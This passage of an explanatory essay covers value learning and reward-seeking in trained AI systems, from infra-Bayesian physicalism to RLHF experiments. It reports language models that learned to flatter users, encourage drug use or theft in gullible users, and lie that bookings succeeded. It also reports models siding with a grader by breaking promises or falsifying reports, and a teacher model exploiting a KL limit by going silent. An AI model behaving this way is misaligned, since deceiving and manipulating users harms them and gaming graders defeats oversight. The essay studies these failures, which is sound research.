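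Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in their original work and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren thinks monotonicity is resolved and that the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory. These positions are compatible, because until someone proves that conservative agents learn well, nobody knows how much the lost property matters.

The example also raises the question of whether a universe objectively runs a program, if the answer can depend on what an agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is part of the universe, so once it learns a fact, the physical world contains that fact. They leave the question open, but it matters for value learning because the AI and its user have to agree about which programs are running.

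Some people will also reject the underlying philosophy. A physicalist agent values a simulated forest exactly as much as a real one, which would not satisfy a user who wants a real forest. Kosoy grants that people may find this objectionable, but adds that they may also find it liberating because they no longer need to ask whether we live in a simulation.

### Computability and the distance from real systems

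With $n$ yes-or-no programs, there are $2^n$ computational universes and $2^{2^n}$ possible values of $\alpha$. Ten programs already give about $10^{308}$ values, and the program for a person is much longer than one that checks whether 91 is prime. A practical method would have to exploit structure in the hypotheses. Kosoy replies that the difficulty depends on the prior, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best policy is uncomputable for AIXI's prior but easy to find for small decision processes. The complexity of the bridge transform is unknown.

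Kosoy and Appel also left a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses to future work, although the case against bridge rules depends on one. Their formalism covers only finite sets and classical physics. Gergely Szűcs has extended it to quantum mechanics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

Physicalist Superimitation is further from use. Kosoy calls it informal and plans to develop it into a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a semi-realistic model, and then a working system, which might or might not resemble deep learning. Kosoy has since renamed Physicalist Superimitation to Computational Superimitation, and the underlying theory to Formal Computational Realism.

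The clearest recent progress is in infra-Bayesianism itself. Appel and Kosoy study an agent that makes $T$ decisions in a row. Each model $M$ assigns to every action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over what the agent might observe, and nature may choose a different one each time, even in response to what the agent has done. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst expected reward for action $a$ under $M$. The regret is the amount by which the agent falls short of the best guaranteed reward:

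$$\mathrm{REG} = \max_{\theta \models M}\Big(T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta \models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always stays within the model's sets. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero, which means that the agent has learned.

Their general result determines which classes of models allow regret to grow no faster than $T$ raised to some power below 1. For tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, repeated over $T$ episodes of length $H$, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, improving on the best earlier bound of order $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. With four times as many episodes, the new bound doubles and the old one grows about two and a half times. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient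 one could achieve the same growth in $T$.

These bounds hold even if no single distribution describes the people around the household robot. But the robot still has fixed actions and observations, and it can calculate its reward from them. A comparable result for Physicalist Superimitation would have to cover an agent that finds both itself and its user among the programs the world runs, and infers its objective from the user. The first step would be to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, which Ogren still listed as future work in 2025. Follow-ups to Kosoy's agenda in 2026 include a post on a compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations and a first paper on "stringological" sequence prediction.

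## What this means for systems trained on human feedback

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model. They then use reinforcement learning to favour responses that score well with a *grader*, which may be a person, a second network that predicts people's ratings, or a program that runs tests. They do not write down a prior over human values, and the finished system has no labelled variables for wants, mistakes and the world, so it is not obvious that the difficulties of value learning apply to it.

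People rate a response after reading it, so the response can change their opinions as well as earn their approval. Their ratings also depend on what they noticed, what they believe and how much they like being agreed with. A system that accurately modelled all these influences would predict the ratings at least as well as one that modelled only what people want.

Suppose people rate 1,000 pairs of answers. In 950 pairs they choose the answer that serves them better, and in the other 50 they choose a flattering answer that serves them worse. A system that chooses the answer that serves people better would match 950 of their choices, while one that chooses the answer they will approve of would match all 1,000. Collecting a million ratings in the same way would not help, because the second system would still match more of them. The ratings alone don't identify the 50 choices as errors, but a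 model of how people make mistakes would.

The argument shows only which system would score best. Training might still find the other kind first, as Shah predicted in his exchange with Wentworth, so we need experiments to find out which kind it produces.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. The model had already had safety training. In each round it talked to the users, other language models supplied a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on the results. They used four kinds of conversation:

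| Conversation | What users tended to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant first experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
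| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then let only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everybody else properly. It used these users' gullibility to get their approval, which a value learner with a good model of human mistakes would have discounted because they were gullible.

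The remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

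The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. The effect did appear in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Real people reward flattery too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models said, on average, that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

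They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an experiment with written scenarios, the effects on people's judgement were larger.

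The same responses therefore changed people's views and earned higher ratings. A learner that took the ratings at face value could not separate the two effects. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated intentions, not their actions, and did not train any model on the ratings. They show that an incentive to flatter exists, while Williams and colleagues show how a model can respond to such an incentive when the users are simulated.

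Flattery can also get past a developer's checks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o validate nearly anything, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics.

### Siding with the grader

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish them by giving models false beliefs about what each party prefers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the method:

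1. A language model writes thousands of memos, articles and other documents set in a world where the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model under test on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare the styles they use.

Let $p$ be how often a model uses a style after learning that the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be how often the other copy, which learned the reverse, uses the same style. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

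$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs both preferences because a model that learns only one may draw conclusions about the other. In an early test, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The inference is reasonable, and it shows how a new belief about the world can change a belief about what somebody wants.

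The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style users preferred. The model's prediction of the evaluators would then have affected what they measured, which is another case of mutual prediction.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

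The preferences can also concern honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could only complete the work by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

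In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late model was therefore mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed only the leadership wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

Training models to cheat on tests had a related effect, making them shift their style further towards the grader's preference on short coding tasks. A model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

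This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents also described an automated grader, so the experiment did not test the theory's prediction that a model rated by people would learn to follow whatever those people approved of.

### Predicting what people would never do

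Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its base model. Because the base model predicts what people would write, they hope that this will rule out radically inhuman behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\beta$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

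If the base policy gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, always taking that action adds about 10 bits of divergence. If the base policy gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the divergence from trusted people's actual behaviour would therefore prevent the agent from doing anything those people would never do.

But the base model only predicts what those people would do, and a careful predictor rarely gives anything zero probability. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if the predictor is an ideal Bayesian one, the limit becomes unreliable once the agent is capable enough.

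Under one hypothesis, people always behave roughly as they have so far. Under a second, they behave the same way until some event $E$ first happens, and from then on they do whatever earns the most reward. The second hypothesis is absurd, but both make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier observation can favor the first over it. If the second takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, a simplicity prior gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, and the posterior keeps that ratio.

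Once $E$ happens, an agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward for a total cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian predictor, $x$ the history so far, $U$ the agent's objective and $v$ any value below the best achievable. The theorem guarantees a policy worth more than $v$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x)) + d \quad\text{bits},$$

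where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies each item. The third term covers a number that the search for the policy needs, and $d$ is a small constant.

Suppose the switch requires a total of 300 bits. Even a limit as low as 0.1 bits per word allows 1,000 bits over 10,000 words, which is more than enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per word.

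More data helps very little. It affects the bound only because, as more things happen, the simplest event still to come becomes more complex to describe. That complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This gap differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Their agent knows what a person would do in every situation but still can't tell what the person wants. Here the agent doesn't know what people would do in situations that have never arisen, and an open-minded learner has to take seriously many strange hypotheses in which human behaviour depends on a fact about the world, namely whether $E$ has happened. An agent with a good world model could recognise such an event, or wait for one, and then act in a way that its model of people had merely not ruled out.

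Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in the language model Mixtral. It played a teacher in a conversation with a student, and earned reward when a second program classified the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the teacher's divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats (about 29 bits) over the whole conversation, it learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the base model assigns a higher probability to empty replies once it has seen a few.

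Even with half that limit, the teacher was often silent. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that teachers in real conversations are silent even that often. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the base model to the trained ones about 85 to 89 per cent of the time.

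The experiment confirms that a trained agent can exploit a predictor's tendency to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviour. It does not confirm the more alarming part of the theory, in which an agent finds a nearly optimal plan and carries it out against people's wishes. That part assumes an ideal predictor, a very capable planner and an objective that is harmful to maximise.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, so the probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. If the hypothesis that correctly describes the trusted people is among the plausible ones, a limit based on this predictor is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. But this guarantee depends on realizability, and nobody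 knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently. The agent must also have someone to ask, and asking does not protect that person from the agent's influence.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

One objection to all this is that reward shapes a trained system without becoming what the system aims at. Alex Turner is the best-known proponent of this view, and raised it in reply to Demski's post on stable pointers to value. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a network with parameters $\phi$ takes an action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, and changes by

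$$\eta\, r\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The network does not need to represent the reward, let alone try to increase it.

Suppose a model is rewarded for repairing software. If it succeeded by reasoning about the fault, training strengthens that reasoning. The model might come to aim at working software, and it would then have no reason to take over the mechanism that gives the reward. It might even avoid doing so, because taking over the mechanism could make it care less about working software. This is possible even though training selects for reward, because training also selects for everything that reliably goes with reward. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal.

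This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. Demski accepted this but argued that the real problem is that no feedback favours the intended aim over an accurate model of the feedback process. Turner answered that the order of training could matter. If a system adopted its task as an aim before it had learned anything about its training, later rewards might never create a competing aim. Demski doubted that order has much effect in large networks.

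That order is harder to arrange with language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since given this as one reason he considers reward-seeking more likely than he once did. The choice of algorithm may also matter. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's view with the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

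The o3 results do not settle the dispute. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Breaking a promise to finish a task is also different from tampering with the reward. But the results count against the hope that training strengthens only task-related reasoning, since changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior.

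I think Turner's argument works better against predictions that AI systems will seize control of their reward than against concerns about flattery. The model that lied about bookings could have learned to tell users what they liked to hear without having thumbs-ups as a goal, because the feedback directly strengthened that habit.

### Training on fixed data

Another argument is that developers can recreate Alexei's position during training. They collect text and judgements in advance, then train the model on them, so nothing the model does in training can change what people wrote. If it learns good values there, the argument continues, it may keep them after deployment, along with its other abilities.

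A model cannot rig judgements that people made before it existed, so learning from fixed data is uninfluenceable in that respect. But the judgements still contain whatever mistakes people made. For example, raters may have preferred flattery or failed to notice that a booking had failed. The data also do not determine how people would act in situations that have not arisen, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

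A simple interface, such as text, may not protect people once a model is in use, though some defenders of fixed data hope it will. Attackers break into web servers even though these exchange only well-defined messages with the outside world. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants changed their views after exchanging only text with a model.

The boundary also depends on where the data came from. In each round, Williams and colleagues trained their model on a fixed set of conversations that an earlier version had taken part in, so the model had helped produce its own training data. The same is true when developers retrain a model on its users' ratings, even if each training run is offline.

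If a model keeps learning while people use it, the separation disappears. Suppose 30 per cent of users prefer flattery, and each month a flattering model wins over a tenth of the rest. After four months, 54 per cent prefer it. A model that began by flattering everyone, perhaps because of a fault in its early data, would then receive ratings that favoured flattery. This can happen without the model planning to change anybody, as with the agent that would never start giving heroin but would not stop once it had started.

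These numbers are invented, and the experiments do not show whether such a loop would be strong in practice. Williams and colleagues retrained their model repeatedly, but their simulated users did not acquire new tastes between rounds. Cheng and colleagues studied real people whose views did change, but the models they talked to did not learn from them.
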